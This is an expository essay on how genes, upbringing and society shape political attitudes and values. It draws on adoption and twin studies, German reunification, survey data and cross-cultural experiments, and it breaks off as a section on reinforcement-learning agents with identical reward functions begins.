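Adoptees can resemble their adoptive parents only through environment, unless the agency chose those parents because they resembled the birth parents. Adoptees can resemble their birth parents through genes, the pregnancy, and whatever happened in the months before the adoption. Researchers call genes and pregnancy *pre-birth factors*, and everything later *post-birth factors*. A pre-birth effect is therefore an upper limit on the effect of genes, which is in turn an upper limit on the effect of inherited differences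 in reward circuitry.

### From resemblance to shares

As an invented example, suppose that parents' and children's scores for authoritarianism correlate at 0.40 in families with birth children and at 0.15 in adoptive families. The home then accounts for 0.15 of the 0.40 correlation, and pre-birth factors account for the other 0.25. If pregnancy makes no difference and couples are no more alike than strangers, the additive genetic share A is twice 0.25, or 0.50, because a child gets only half of its genes from each parent.

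The 0.15 is the correlation between one parent's answers and the child's, so one parent's answers explain about 2 per cent of the variance in the child's (0.15 squared). It does not measure the share of variation due to the whole home, which can matter a good deal even if the parents' own opinions are poor predictors of the child's. The correlation between two unrelated children adopted into one family is a better measure. It equals the shared-environment share C, because it reflects everything the two have in common, including the neighbourhood, the school and the parents' friends.

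### Political attitudes after thirty

Most twin evidence suggests the influence of the home weakens once people leave it. Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, tested this with 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. The families had joined a Minnesota study of siblings when the children were teenagers. The adoptees, many of them from South Korea, had joined their new families at an average age of about five months.

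Parents and children answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, which the Association for Psychological Science lists as political orientation, authoritarianism, egalitarianism, retribution, religiousness, social liberalism and economic liberalism. Willoughby and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the resemblances between family members. The model includes each parent's genetic and non-genetic influence on a child, as well as passive gene–environment correlation, which arises in biological families because the same parents supply both the genes and the home.

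Parents' and children's attitudes were strongly correlated in both kinds of family. For most of the seven attitudes, there was significant evidence that mothers and fathers each influenced their children, both through genes and through the parental environment. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, and the parental environment had its largest effects on political orientation and egalitarianism.

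The result for political orientation fits the twin evidence, in which party affiliation and answers to questions about "left" and "right" depended more on learning than most opinions did. People may learn a political label from their parents and keep it.

Egalitarianism is harder to explain because it is close to the opposite of social dominance, and the German twin study by Kandler and colleagues found no appreciable effect of the parental environment on social dominance. The study may have missed an effect because its questionnaire was short, and its twins were younger. The two countries may also differ, since opinions about equality in the United States are closely tied to party, and children who learn a party allegiance at home may acquire those opinions with it.

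Parental influence persists past 30, which counts against the simplest version of the continuous-learning account, in which people lose their childhood lessons once they live among others. It doesn't refute the account, because most people in their thirties still see their parents, and many live among people like their parents. They are still getting some of the same rewards they got as children. Children may also have influenced their parents. The parents' attitudes were measured when their children were adults, so a grown daughter might already have changed her father's mind about gay marriage.

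Abrahamson, Baker and Caspi (2002), in *Rebellious Teens?*, followed 654 adopted and non-adopted children in Colorado from age 12 to 15. The shared environment had a significant effect on conservatism and religious attitudes. Genes had no detectable effect on religious attitudes, but they already had a significant effect on conservatism at 12, which is another reason to doubt the twin studies that found almost no genetic influence before 20.

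Religiousness showed no genetic influence in the Colorado teenagers but one of the largest genetic influences in the Minnesota adults. The two studies used different people and different questionnaires, so the gap between them is weaker evidence than a change in the same people would be. Still, continuous learning predicts a gap in this direction, because most 13-year-olds go to church if their parents do, whether or not they find it rewarding, and by 35 they can stop.

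### Voting and running for office

Swedish researchers have two advantages over those in Minnesota. Official registers identify many adoptees' birth parents as well as their adoptive parents, and they record what people did, so researchers don't have to rely on questionnaires. Voting or standing for office is a real choice that takes time, which brings it closer to final values than a questionnaire answer, though it doesn't show which policies someone wants.

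Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson (2014), in *Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting*, found that adoptees were more likely to vote if their birth parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The two influences were about equally large. Most of these adoptees were around 40 and knew nothing about their birth parents, so they were very unlikely to be copying them.

The two influences also interacted. The adoptive home had a larger effect on adoptees whose birth mothers did not vote. One possible reason is that turnout in Sweden is high, usually above 80 per cent. Someone already inclined to vote will probably do so after any ordinary upbringing, so the home can make little difference. Because the two influences interact, the size of each one's effect depends on the other.

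In 2022 Oskarsson, Ahlskog, Dawes and Lindgren studied the question again, using three national elections. This time the post-birth effect was about twice the pre-birth effect. The post-birth effect was largest among voters aged 18, and the pre-birth effect was largest among those aged 50. The Colorado and Minnesota results suggest the same trend with age for religion, but here the trend appears within one country, using one outcome and one method.

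#### Candidates

Running for office is much rarer than voting, and less than 1 per cent of the electorate does it in a typical Swedish election. Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, examined about 10,000 adoptees born between 1960 and 1980, and about 2 million other people of the same ages. They counted anyone who had stood in at least one of ten elections from 1982 to 2014 as a candidate. For people raised by their birth parents, they estimated

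child ran = β₀ + β₁ × (parent ran) + error

and for adoptees

child ran = α₀ + α₁ × (birth parent ran) + α₂ × (adoptive parent ran) + error

Each "ran" variable is 1 for a candidate and 0 for anyone else, so β₁ is the difference in the chance of running between people whose parent ran and people whose parent didn't. α₁ is the part of that difference due to pre-birth factors, and α₂ is the part due to post-birth factors. If adoption itself changes nothing, α₁ and α₂ should add up to β₁. Most adoption researchers can't check this, because they have no data on the birth parents and must estimate α₁ by subtracting α₂ from β₁.

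People were more than twice as likely to run for office if a parent had run. α₁ and α₂ were equal in size and added up to approximately β₁. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 2 per cent of people without a candidate parent run and 5 per cent of people with one do, each source would account for about 1.5 of the 3 extra percentage points.

The sum gives some reason to trust the method. The two parts would probably not have added up so neatly if adoptees had been unusually distant from their new parents, or if the agencies had matched families closely, though errors in opposite directions could still have cancelled out.

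Oskarsson and colleagues also tested possible explanations for both effects. Cognitive ability and leadership-related personality traits, as measured by military conscription tests, did not explain the pre-birth effect. The post-birth effect was not due to the children's education, but it was strong between adoptive mothers and their daughters, which suggests that the daughters were following their mothers' example.

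We therefore still don't know what birth parents pass on to their children. It could be a difference in reward, such as a greater innate enjoyment of status or argument. A greater tolerance of criticism or a good voice would also fit the evidence, but neither would be a difference in reward.

#### Political engagement in Minnesota

Researchers later asked the Minnesota families about political engagement too. Parents and their grown children, who were in their thirties on average, reported how often they voted, contacted politicians and attended local meetings. They also rated how strongly they agreed that every citizen has a duty to stay informed and vote.

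The researchers had no data on birth parents, so they compared adoptive and biological families. Adoptive parents' engagement did not significantly predict their children's on any of the four questions. Parents and children were more alike in their belief in a civic duty in biological families than in adoptive ones, which points to a pre-birth effect. The evidence for such an effect was weaker for contacting politicians and not significant for voting or meetings.

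On voting, the Swedish results deserve far more weight than the Minnesota ones. The two appear to conflict, because in Sweden the adoptive home mattered at least as much as the birth parents. But the Minnesota sample was small and could have missed a home effect as large as the Swedish one. The researchers themselves say their estimates are too noisy to establish that pre-birth effects are larger than post-birth ones. The Swedish study also used official records of who voted, while the Minnesota study relied on participants to remember and admit whether they had.

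### Twins raised apart

Identical twins adopted by different families offer the most direct estimate of heritability. They have the same genes and different homes, so if agencies placed them independently, their correlation is the share of variation due to genes, with no need to double or subtract anything. The estimate includes effects of genes in combination, which the ordinary twin formulas handle badly, and it doesn't depend on the equal-environments assumption.

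Twins raised apart are rare. The psychologist Thomas Bouchard began looking for them in 1979, for the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values* (Waller et al., 1990) compared 53 identical and 31 fraternal pairs raised apart with several hundred pairs raised together. Genes accounted for about half of the variation on each of its five measures of religiousness.

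Right-wing authoritarianism gave a similar result. In 39 identical and 38 fraternal twin pairs raised apart, analysed together with 857 pairs raised together, genes accounted for about 50 per cent of the variation and the non-shared environment for 35 per cent. The other 15 per cent could have come from the shared home or from parents who resembled each other, and the study could not separate the two effects. Similarity in cognitive ability did not explain why the twins' scores were alike.

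Bouchard and colleagues reported in 2003 that identical twins raised apart correlated at about 0.6 on the Wilson–Patterson conservatism scale. That is close to the 0.65 for identical twins raised together in Virginia, who answered a version of the same questionnaire. If the two samples are comparable, growing up in the same home did little to make identical twins' politics more alike.

These correlations are all imprecise. With 54 identical pairs, about the number in the conservatism study, a correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.09. The twins were also not all completely separated. Relatives raised some of them, and some pairs had been in contact for years before Bouchard's team tested them. Twins who already know they are alike may also be more willing to volunteer. Upbringing by relatives, contact between twins and self-selection would all make the correlations overstate genetic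 influence, although contact in adulthood does not seem to make ordinary twins' attitudes more alike.

Another limit, which more careful recruiting could not have removed, is that nearly all the pairs grew up in the same decades and in either one country or two similar ones. Both twins could hear about the same churches and political parties. Genes that dispose people to be devout can make such twins similarly devout because both have religions available to follow.

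### One pair in South Korea and the United States

Nancy Segal and Yoon-Mi Hur (2022), in *Personality Traits, Mental Abilities and Other Individual Differences*, describe a pair with less in common. The identical twins were born in Seoul in 1974. One got lost at a market when she was two, and an American couple later adopted her. She learned that she had a twin only after giving a DNA sample to a South Korean programme that reunites families. The sisters were in their mid-forties when Segal and Hur tested them.

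Their homes had been very different. The twin in South Korea described a close, supportive family. The one in the United States described a stricter, more religious home with more conflict, and her adoptive parents had divorced.

Despite this, their personalities were similar overall, and both were high in conscientiousness. They had the same level of self-esteem and were similarly satisfied with their jobs. But their IQ scores differed by 16 points, compared with an average of about 7 in earlier pairs raised apart. The American twin, who had the lower score, had suffered three concussions as an adult.

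Segal and Hur also measured cultural values, and in these each twin resembled the people around her. The twin who grew up in the United States put more weight on personal independence (individualism), while her sister put more weight on the group and its obligations (collectivism).

This is about as close as real life comes to the two children in the fishing port and the inland town. If the twins' reward circuitry was as alike as their genes, it produced similar temperaments but different priorities. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that personality comes from genes and values from the country.

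One pair can't support that. Any two people will differ on some scales and agree on others, so Segal and Hur would need to compare the sisters with many pairs raised in one country to know whether their difference in values is unusual. The sisters' upbringings also differed in more than country. A harsh home, or getting lost at two and starting again in a foreign language, might make someone value independence anywhere. The girls also shared their first two years, so their similarities are not purely genetic. The case does show that people with identical genes can hold different cultural values, but finding out how large such differences usually are would take studies of whole populations.

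### Selective placement

Researchers will overestimate the effect of the home if agencies match children with adoptive parents who resemble their birth parents. If an agency gives the babies of religious mothers to religious couples, for example, the children will resemble their adoptive parents partly through genes. Suppose birth and adoptive parents' religiousness correlates at 0.2, and birth parents' religiousness correlates at 0.25 with their children's through genes. Matching alone will then produce a correlation of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 between child and adoptive parent, a third of the 0.15 in the invented example above.

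In Sweden, official guidance on matching children with adoptive parents changed over the years, and Oskarsson and colleagues think some matching probably persisted. But they could include both birth and adoptive parents in the same equation, which removes the problem to the extent that the parents' recorded behaviour captures what the social workers were matching on. Most of the children moved in with their adoptive parents when they were between 3 and 12 months old. Few looked up their birth parents later, so knowledge of a birth parent's political career can't explain much.

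International adoption further reduces the risk of matching, because agencies usually know little about the birth parents. In *How Large Are the Effects from Changes in Family Environment?*, Bruce Sacerdote (2007) studied something close to an experiment, in which an American agency assigned Korean children to approved families in an order unrelated to the children's characteristics. The shared environment explained 14 per cent of the variation in how much education the adoptees got, but 33 per cent of the variation in their drinking. Drinking is hardly a moral value, but adults choose it repeatedly, and matching can explain almost none of the home's clear effect on it.

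Studying these families introduces a bias in the opposite direction. Adoptees who look nothing like their parents may feel less close to them, and closeness helps parents pass on their politics. The home might therefore matter more in ordinary families than it does for international adoptees.

### Ordinary homes and unusual ones

Agencies screen adoptive parents, so few adopted children grow up with parents who are very poor, violent or addicted to drugs. *The Environments of Adopted and Non-Adopted Youth* (McGue et al., 2007) found that socioeconomic status varied 18 per cent less among the adoptive Minnesota families than among the non-adoptive ones, and parents' antisocial behaviour and drug problems varied 41 per cent less.

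A narrower range of homes lowers the share of variation that researchers attribute to the home. If differences between homes contribute 20 of 100 units of variance in some attitude, the home's share is 20 per cent. If adoptive homes vary 41 per cent less, that contribution falls to 11.8 units and the total to 91.8. The home's share is then about 13 per cent, even though homes affect children in the same way as before.

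Mike Stoolmiller argued in 1999 that this problem was severe, and that after correction the shared environment could account for as much as half of the variation in IQ. McGue and colleagues disagreed. In the families they studied, the restricted range had no effect on how similar adoptive siblings were in delinquency, drug use or IQ. Their evidence is more direct, but it doesn't settle the matter for values. That depends on the range of political and religious outlooks among the families, and the study accepted only families within driving distance of a laboratory in Minneapolis and Saint Paul.

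This objection applies less to the Swedish estimates. α₂ is the effect of having an adoptive parent who ran for office rather than one who did not, and it stays the same even if few adoptive parents ran. C, by contrast, is a share of whatever variation the sample contains.

But neither kind of figure measures the effect of homes that are missing from the sample. Even if the differences among the sampled homes have little effect, a home outside that range could have a large one, just as a tomato plant can tolerate a two-degree change in temperature but die in a frost.

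Romanian orphanages provided an example of an environment outside the range that adoption studies usually cover. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children to foster families or to care as usual, which for most meant staying in an institution. Smyke and colleagues (2010), in *Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children*, assessed them at three and a half. About half of the foster children had a secure attachment to the person who looked after them, compared with fewer than one in five of the others and about two-thirds of children who had always lived with their families. Wanting one particular person when frightened is among the earliest attachments most people form. Nearly every home in an adoption study provides the care this attachment needs, so comparing those homes with one another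 could not have shown how much it depends on that care.

In 1924 the behaviourist John Watson made the most famous claim about unusual upbringings. He offered to take a dozen healthy infants and train any of them to become a doctor, an artist or a thief, whatever their talents (quoted in Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues, 2023, *A Century of Behavioral Genetics at the University of Minnesota*). He admitted that he was going beyond the facts. Adoption studies make the claim look implausible as a description of ordinary parents, whose children often turn out unlike them. But Watson asked for "my own specified world to bring them up in", which adoptive parents don't have. Their children go to school, make friends the parents didn't choose, and leave home at about eighteen.

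## Similar genes in different societies

A government can come closer than any parent to controlling the "specified world" that Watson asked for. It can run the schools, own the newspapers, decide what jobs pay and stop people from leaving. If two governments treat similar populations differently, researchers can compare millions of people on each side, rather than a single pair like the Korean–American twins.

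### Divided Germany

The Allies split Germany at the end of the Second World War, and for about forty years the East had a communist government that kept incomes close together. In 1988 East German graduates took home 15 per cent more than manual workers, compared with 70 per cent more in the West. In October 1990 the East joined the West and adopted its political and economic system, so people from both sides have lived under much the same rules ever since.

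In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) examined whether living under communism in East Germany affected how much people wanted the state to provide after reunification. They used an annual survey of the same German households. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, the old, families, and people who need care. They counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for state provision. They grouped people by where they had lived before reunification, and adjusted for age, income, education, occupation and family size.

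In 1997 East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favour state provision, depending on the question. Five years later the gap had shrunk by 2.3 to 6.9 points. At that pace it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

The gap was much larger among older people. East Germans born after 1975, who were children or young teenagers when the Berlin Wall fell, differed from West Germans of the same age by 3 to 11 points. Among people born in 1930 or earlier, the difference was 21 to 49 points. Longer experience of communism probably explains this pattern. Age alone can't, because older West Germans tended to want less from the state than younger ones did.

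Self-interest explained part of the gap. The eastern states were poorer and received large payments from the rest of the country, and adjusting for these payments removed about a quarter of the difference. Beliefs may explain another part. East Germans were 11 points more likely to think that social conditions determine what a person can do in life, although adjusting for this belief made little difference to the gap. Someone might also favour state pensions only because they expect the state to run them better. The answers are therefore imperfect evidence of final values, but they match how people voted. In 1998 the successor to East Germany's ruling party won about 20 per cent of the vote in the East and 1 or 2 per cent in the West.

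Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that about two-thirds of the narrowing between 1997 and 2002 came from people changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. The continuous-learning account predicts that adults will change their minds in this way when their society changes.

When interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, the narrowing had slowed sharply. On care for the sick, the gap had closed by only 1.5 points in fifteen years and still stood at 9.8, so at that rate it would last another 98 years. The gap was on course to disappear soon only on unemployment. The 2,327 people who answered in all three years showed no significant convergence after 2002 on any question. Nearly all the later narrowing came from younger generations replacing older ones. West Germans had meanwhile come to favour state provision more.

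The continuous-learning account does not easily explain why people who had spent 27 years under the western system had stopped moving towards western opinion. The account could still be right if their surroundings never became fully western, which is possible because most East Germans stayed in the East, among neighbours with the same past. East Germans who had moved west by the time of the earlier surveys were less than half as far from West German opinion as those who had stayed. But the people who moved may always have been less attached to the state.

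The difference also appears among people who never lived under communism. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East were more favourable to state provision, and the difference was statistically significant on two of the five questions. Being born in an eastern state had no detectable effect after accounting for parents' origin. The sample had fewer than 900 young people, and most had either both an eastern parent and an eastern birthplace or neither, so this is only weak evidence that parents mattered more than surroundings. It is consistent with the Minnesota adoption study, in which parents had a lasting influence on political orientation.

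#### How alike the two populations were

The comparison assumes that East and West Germans would have held similar views without the division. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) used pre-war records to show that their views would probably have differed anyway. The Allies drew the border along old provincial boundaries, between provinces that already differed. In the election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 40.6 per cent of the vote in the future East and 25.4 per cent in the future West, and the Communists did nearly twice as well in the East. Workers also made up a larger share of the eastern labour force, and the East was 91 per cent Protestant, compared with 49 per cent in the West.

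About a fifth of the East German population moved west before the Wall went up in 1961. The people who left were better educated than average and more often self-employed, and in later surveys they wanted a smaller role for the state than even native West Germans did. Since political attitudes are partly heritable, this migration may have made the two populations slightly different genetically.

A rough calculation suggests how much the migration could matter. In the statistical model behind the 1997 figures, the gap is about 0.4 of a *standard deviation*, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread around the average. Suppose the fifth who left were, on average, half a standard deviation less favourable to the state than the population they came from. Their departure would have raised the average among those who stayed by 0.125 of a standard deviation, about a third of the gap. If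 the attitude is 40 per cent heritable, only about 0.05 of a standard deviation would reach the next generation through genes.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln answered this kind of objection by arguing that old differences and migration would leave a permanent gap, whereas individuals' views were converging. That explains the part of the gap that closed by 2002, but the part that has remained since could come from communism, from the years before it, or from both. Becker and colleagues themselves accept that communism had some lasting effect on political preferences, giving most weight to the evidence that views varied with the number of years people had spent under the regime.

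### Opinion change without a change of regime

Attitudes can change more than this in a country that keeps the same constitution and much the same population. In 1996, when Gallup first asked Americans whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages, 27 per cent said yes. Support reached 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023 and was 68 per cent in May 2025. Support fell much more among Republicans, from 55 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2025.

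The sociologist Dawn Baunach used an older series of surveys to break down the increase between 1988 and 2006. About two-thirds of it came from people changing their minds and one-third from younger generations replacing older ones, a similar split to the one in Germany between 1997 and 2002.

These figures may overstate how much people's final values changed. Someone who always cared about fairness and family life could have opposed same-sex marriage in 1996 and supported it in 2016 because a nephew had come out. That person's values would be the same, but their belief about whom those values covered would have changed. Other people may have come to value tolerance for its own sake, and answers to a yes-or-no question don't distinguish between these two kinds of change.

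### How a heritable attitude can change

Attitudes to gay rights were partly heritable in the Virginia twin survey. A partly heritable attitude can still move by 40 points in 30 years, even though a population's genes barely change in that time.

The explanation is that heritability concerns only the differences between people at one time. We can write a person's attitude as a sum:

attitude = average at the time + genetic deviation + environmental deviation

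Twin correlations depend only on how far each twin is from the average. If everyone's attitude rises by the same amount, rMZ and rDZ don't change, and neither does the heritability calculated from them. Height works the same way. South Korean women born in the 1990s are about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier, mostly because of better food and health, but tall parents still have taller children than their neighbours do.

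Suppose that American attitudes to same-sex marriage follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that people favour it if their score is above zero. The average score must then have been −0.61 in 1996, when 27 per cent were in favour, and +0.47 in 2025, when 68 per cent were. A rise of 1.08 for everybody would produce the whole change. If the score was 40 per cent heritable in 1996, it would still be 40 per cent heritable in 2025, and the people most opposed in 1996 could still be the most opposed today.

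Genes could not plausibly have caused such a shift. Animal breeders predict how far selection will move a trait in one generation with a simple rule:

change in average = heritability × (average of the parents − average of the whole population)

With a heritability of 0.40, selection could produce a change of 1.08 standard deviations in one generation only if parents averaged 2.7 standard deviations above the rest. This would require that only the most supportive 1 per cent or so of Americans had children. Even then, only the new generation would have changed, whereas most of the actual change took place in people already alive.

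Real shifts are less uniform than this, as the recent fall among Republicans shows. If genes influence how readily people adopt a new opinion, the opinion's heritability could rise or fall as the average changes.

A twin study of one country in one decade also leaves out the variation between countries and decades. If researchers pooled Americans from 1996 with an equal number from 2025, the difference between the two years would add 0.54², or about 0.29, to a variance of 1. The heritability of the same attitude would then fall from 0.40 to 0.40 ÷ 1.29, or 0.31, even though the genes' effects had not changed.

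### The fixation index

Researchers comparing whole societies need a measure of how much the societies differ relative to the people within them. They have borrowed one from population genetics, the *fixation index*, usually written F_ST:

F_ST = variance between groups ÷ total variance

The index runs from 0, when the groups have identical averages, to 1, when all the variation lies between them. In an example from Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us*, everyone in one population has blue eyes and everyone in another has brown eyes, so the index is 1. The same formula works for opinions if each survey question replaces a gene.

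Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question about whether divorce is acceptable, and 30 per cent of one and 70 per cent of the other say yes. Overall, half the people say yes. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share saying yes times the share saying no, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's share is 0.2 away from the overall share, so the variance between groups is 0.2² = 0.04. The index is 0.04 ÷ 0.25 = 0.16.

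So even when most of one group approves and most of the other disapproves, 84 per cent of the variance is still within the groups. By the same arithmetic, a 17-point gap around the middle of the scale, like the largest one in Germany in 1997, gives an index of only about 0.03. Forty years of communism changed the average opinion a good deal, but which side of the border people lived on was still a poor predictor of their individual opinions.

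In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared the cultural and genetic versions of the index for neighbouring countries. They took the cultural data from the World Values Survey, in which interviewers ask people around the world the same questions about religion, family, work and politics. The cultural index was about 0.08 and the genetic one about 0.005. An index of 0.08 would mean, for example, that 36 per cent of people in one country and 64 per cent in the other answer yes to a question, while 0.005 would mean that a genetic variant has a frequency of about 46 per cent in one and 54 per cent in the other. Discover Magazine's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* presents this as evidence that competition between human groups acts mainly on culture, because groups differ more in culture than in genes.

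In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) measured the cultural index among four herding peoples in northern Kenya, the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana. They asked 759 people about 49 social norms on matters such as raiding, punishment and family life. The index ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between peoples, and was at most 0.058 between clans and territorial sections within a people. For comparison, they cite genetic data on 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the highest value was 0.002.

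Migration helps explain why the two indices differ so much. A woman who marries into a neighbouring people passes on her genes, which makes the two peoples more alike genetically. But she may adopt the customs of her new community, and her children grow up with them, so the cultural difference survives.

Ethnic differences in values are much smaller in many modern states. When economists applied the index to ethnic groups within the same country, only 1 to 2 per cent of the variance in answers to the World Values Survey was between the groups. Shared schools, laws and media may explain this, but the Kenyan questions were also about herding life in particular, which perhaps made them more likely to reveal differences.

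Measurement errors could bias the cultural index in either direction. Careless answers add to the variance within groups but hardly affect a group's average, so they make the index too low. If half the variance in the answers were noise, a measured index of 0.08 would mean a true value of 0.16. Questions whose meaning changes in translation would make the index too high.

The genetic index has a different limitation because it averages over many variants. Two populations could be nearly identical on average and still differ in the few thousand variants that affect some trait, if natural selection had favoured different ones in each place. This is hard to rule out for ancient differences between peoples, but it is very unlikely to explain the change in attitudes to same-sex marriage in the United States, which happened within a few decades.

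### How widely societies differ

Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists studied what people did with money, rather than what they said in surveys, in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers (Henrich and colleagues, 2005). They used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player receives a sum, typically worth a day's wages or more, and offers a share of it to an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares. If not, neither gets anything. If players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer above zero, and the first, expecting this, would offer as little as possible.

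No society behaved like that on average, but some departed from it much further than others. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the average offer was about a quarter of the sum, and almost nobody refused even low offers. Among the Lamalera, Indonesian villagers who hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by elaborate rules, the average offer was well over half. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused even offers of more than half. In their societies, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver.

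The society's way of life predicted offers much better than a player's age, sex or wealth, none of which predicted them consistently. Offers were higher where people bought and sold more in markets, and where making a living depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. These associations are tentative, because there were fifteen societies and often only a few dozen players in each. The players may also have treated the game as a familiar local situation and followed the usual rules for that situation, in which case their offers reflect a custom as much as a final value.

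Larger samples confirm the variation. Worldwide, 69 per cent of people are willing to cooperate with a stranger from their own country, but the figure ranges from 28 per cent in the least cooperative country to 92 per cent in the most. The further apart two countries are in their answers to the World Values Survey, the more their cooperation rates tend to differ.

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) examined the survey's answers on 40 values from 406,185 people in 76 countries, and found that national averages moved apart on 27 of them between 1981 and 2022. Many social scientists had expected differences between countries to shrink as countries traded more and watched the same films. The spread grew most for whether homosexuality can be justified, where the standard deviation of the national averages rose by 141 per cent.

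In the first surveys, for example, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. Countries in Europe, the Americas and Oceania had become more tolerant of individual choices about sex, family and death, while average tolerance in Asia and Africa had stayed about the same. Countries within the same region had grown more alike.

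The set of countries surveyed changed over the years, which might have created a false trend, but Jackson and Medvedev also found divergence in a fixed group of 33 countries. Most of the divergence in that group had happened by the 2000s, and the spread did not grow significantly in the 2010s. The results therefore show that countries with access to the same films and products can diverge in their values for decades, but not that they will continue to do so.

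### What societies have in common

In the same surveys, though, most societies rank values in a similar order. Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) compared the average importance of Schwartz's ten values in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, then checked the result with teachers in 56 countries and students in 54. Benevolence (the welfare of people one knows), self-direction (independent thought and choice) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) ranked highest almost everywhere. Power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. In 83 per cent of the samples, the order correlated at 0.80 or more with the order across all countries combined.

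Countries can still differ greatly, because the correlation measures the order of the values, not their level. Two countries may both rank obedience to custom below kindness to friends and still differ sharply in how much custom matters to them. The order is also based on averages. Some individuals in any country put power first, and the twin studies of values examine these departures from the average.

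Teachers and students are more educated than most people, which probably makes countries look more alike than they are. People also like to appear kind and may not admit to wanting power. But if people everywhere think kindness makes a good impression, that is a kind of agreement.

Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) looked for moral agreement in societies that no survey had reached. They tested a theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for passages that judged any of these behaviours good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961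 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where openly taking things from others could be admired as a show of dominance.

A near-perfect count like this is less informative than it looks, because anthropologists choose what to write down, and a search for passages about bravery or returned favours will tend to find places where people value them. The researchers found most of the seven behaviours in most of the societies, but not all seven in every society. A missing passage could mean either that the society lacked the value or that nobody had recorded it.

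In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 196 more societies by computer. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours and counted how often the words appeared in passages about morality. They again found most of the behaviours in most societies and in every region, with small differences between regions and between ways of making a living. The counts agreed reasonably well with the earlier reading by hand. But a word count shows only that a subject came up. A passage condemning a brave enemy could score the same as one praising a brave son, so the evidence that people approve of these behaviours still comes mainly from the first 60 societies.

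Peoples who agree on broad principles can still differ in how they apply them. Handley and Mathew gave their Kenyan participants 16 short stories in which one character could help or harm another, and varied which group the second character belonged to. All four peoples approved of cooperation, but they differed over who was entitled to it. When the cultural index between two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that someone would endorse cooperating across the boundary fell by nearly half. Cultural and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.93, so it is hard to be sure which one mattered.

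One exception suggests that people adjust the boundary to their circumstances. The Rendille are a small and militarily weak people who depend on the friendship of the stronger Samburu, and they favoured helping the Samburu even more than helping another Rendille clan.

### Shared reward circuitry or shared problems

Universal values might come from the innate reward circuitry that people share. If nearly everyone is born to enjoy company and to find a child's distress unpleasant, nearly everyone will learn to value friends and to look after children, whatever else their society teaches. Twin and adoption studies would miss such values because there would be few inherited differences to detect.

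They might equally come from problems that every society has to solve. People everywhere need help when they are ill, have to divide food, and suffer if neighbours steal from each other. Any group that learns from experience could arrive at similar rules. Groups that didn't might break up, lose members to more successful neighbours, or copy those neighbours. Schwartz and Bardi favour a largely similar explanation, in which the shared order of values reflects what societies need to function.

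Evidence from infants could favour the first explanation, since babies have had little time to learn what works. In one series of experiments, babies under a year old watched a puppet struggle up a hill while a second puppet helped it and a third pushed it down, and most reached for the helper. When 37 laboratories jointly repeated the experiment with several hundred babies, about half chose the helper, as expected by chance. A preference for helpers may develop early, but the best evidence that babies have it in their first year is now much weaker.

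Differences between societies favour the second explanation for at least some values. The Machiguenga in Peru and the Lamalera in Indonesia presumably had much the same reward circuitry, but their offers in the ultimatum game varied with how they made a living. If that circuitry fixed a particular idea of a fair share, the two groups should have agreed on one.

The two explanations also depend on each other. People learn from a shared problem only if they find its consequences good or bad. A village can learn to share food because hunger hurts, and people can learn to stay honest because they dislike disapproval. A creature with a very different reward function could live through the same famine and learn nothing about sharing. Conversely, a liking for approval leads people to value generosity only where others approve of it, which is more likely where everyone benefits from generosity.

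So innate reward probably shapes some values more than others. Caring for one's own children is a strong candidate for innate reward, because other mammals do it without rules or teachers, and because altering a single receptor can change whom a vole bonds with even when the problems it faces stay the same. Respect for property and fair division are better candidates for learned solutions, since societies disagree so much about what counts as property and how large a fair share is.

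## Game-playing agents with one reward and different training levels

An artificial agent's reward function is a few lines of code, so researchers can copy it exactly, change only the situations in which the agents train, and compare what the agents pursue afterwards. This avoids a problem with comparing villagers in Peru and whale hunters in Indonesia, since no one can check that the two groups had the same reward circuitry.

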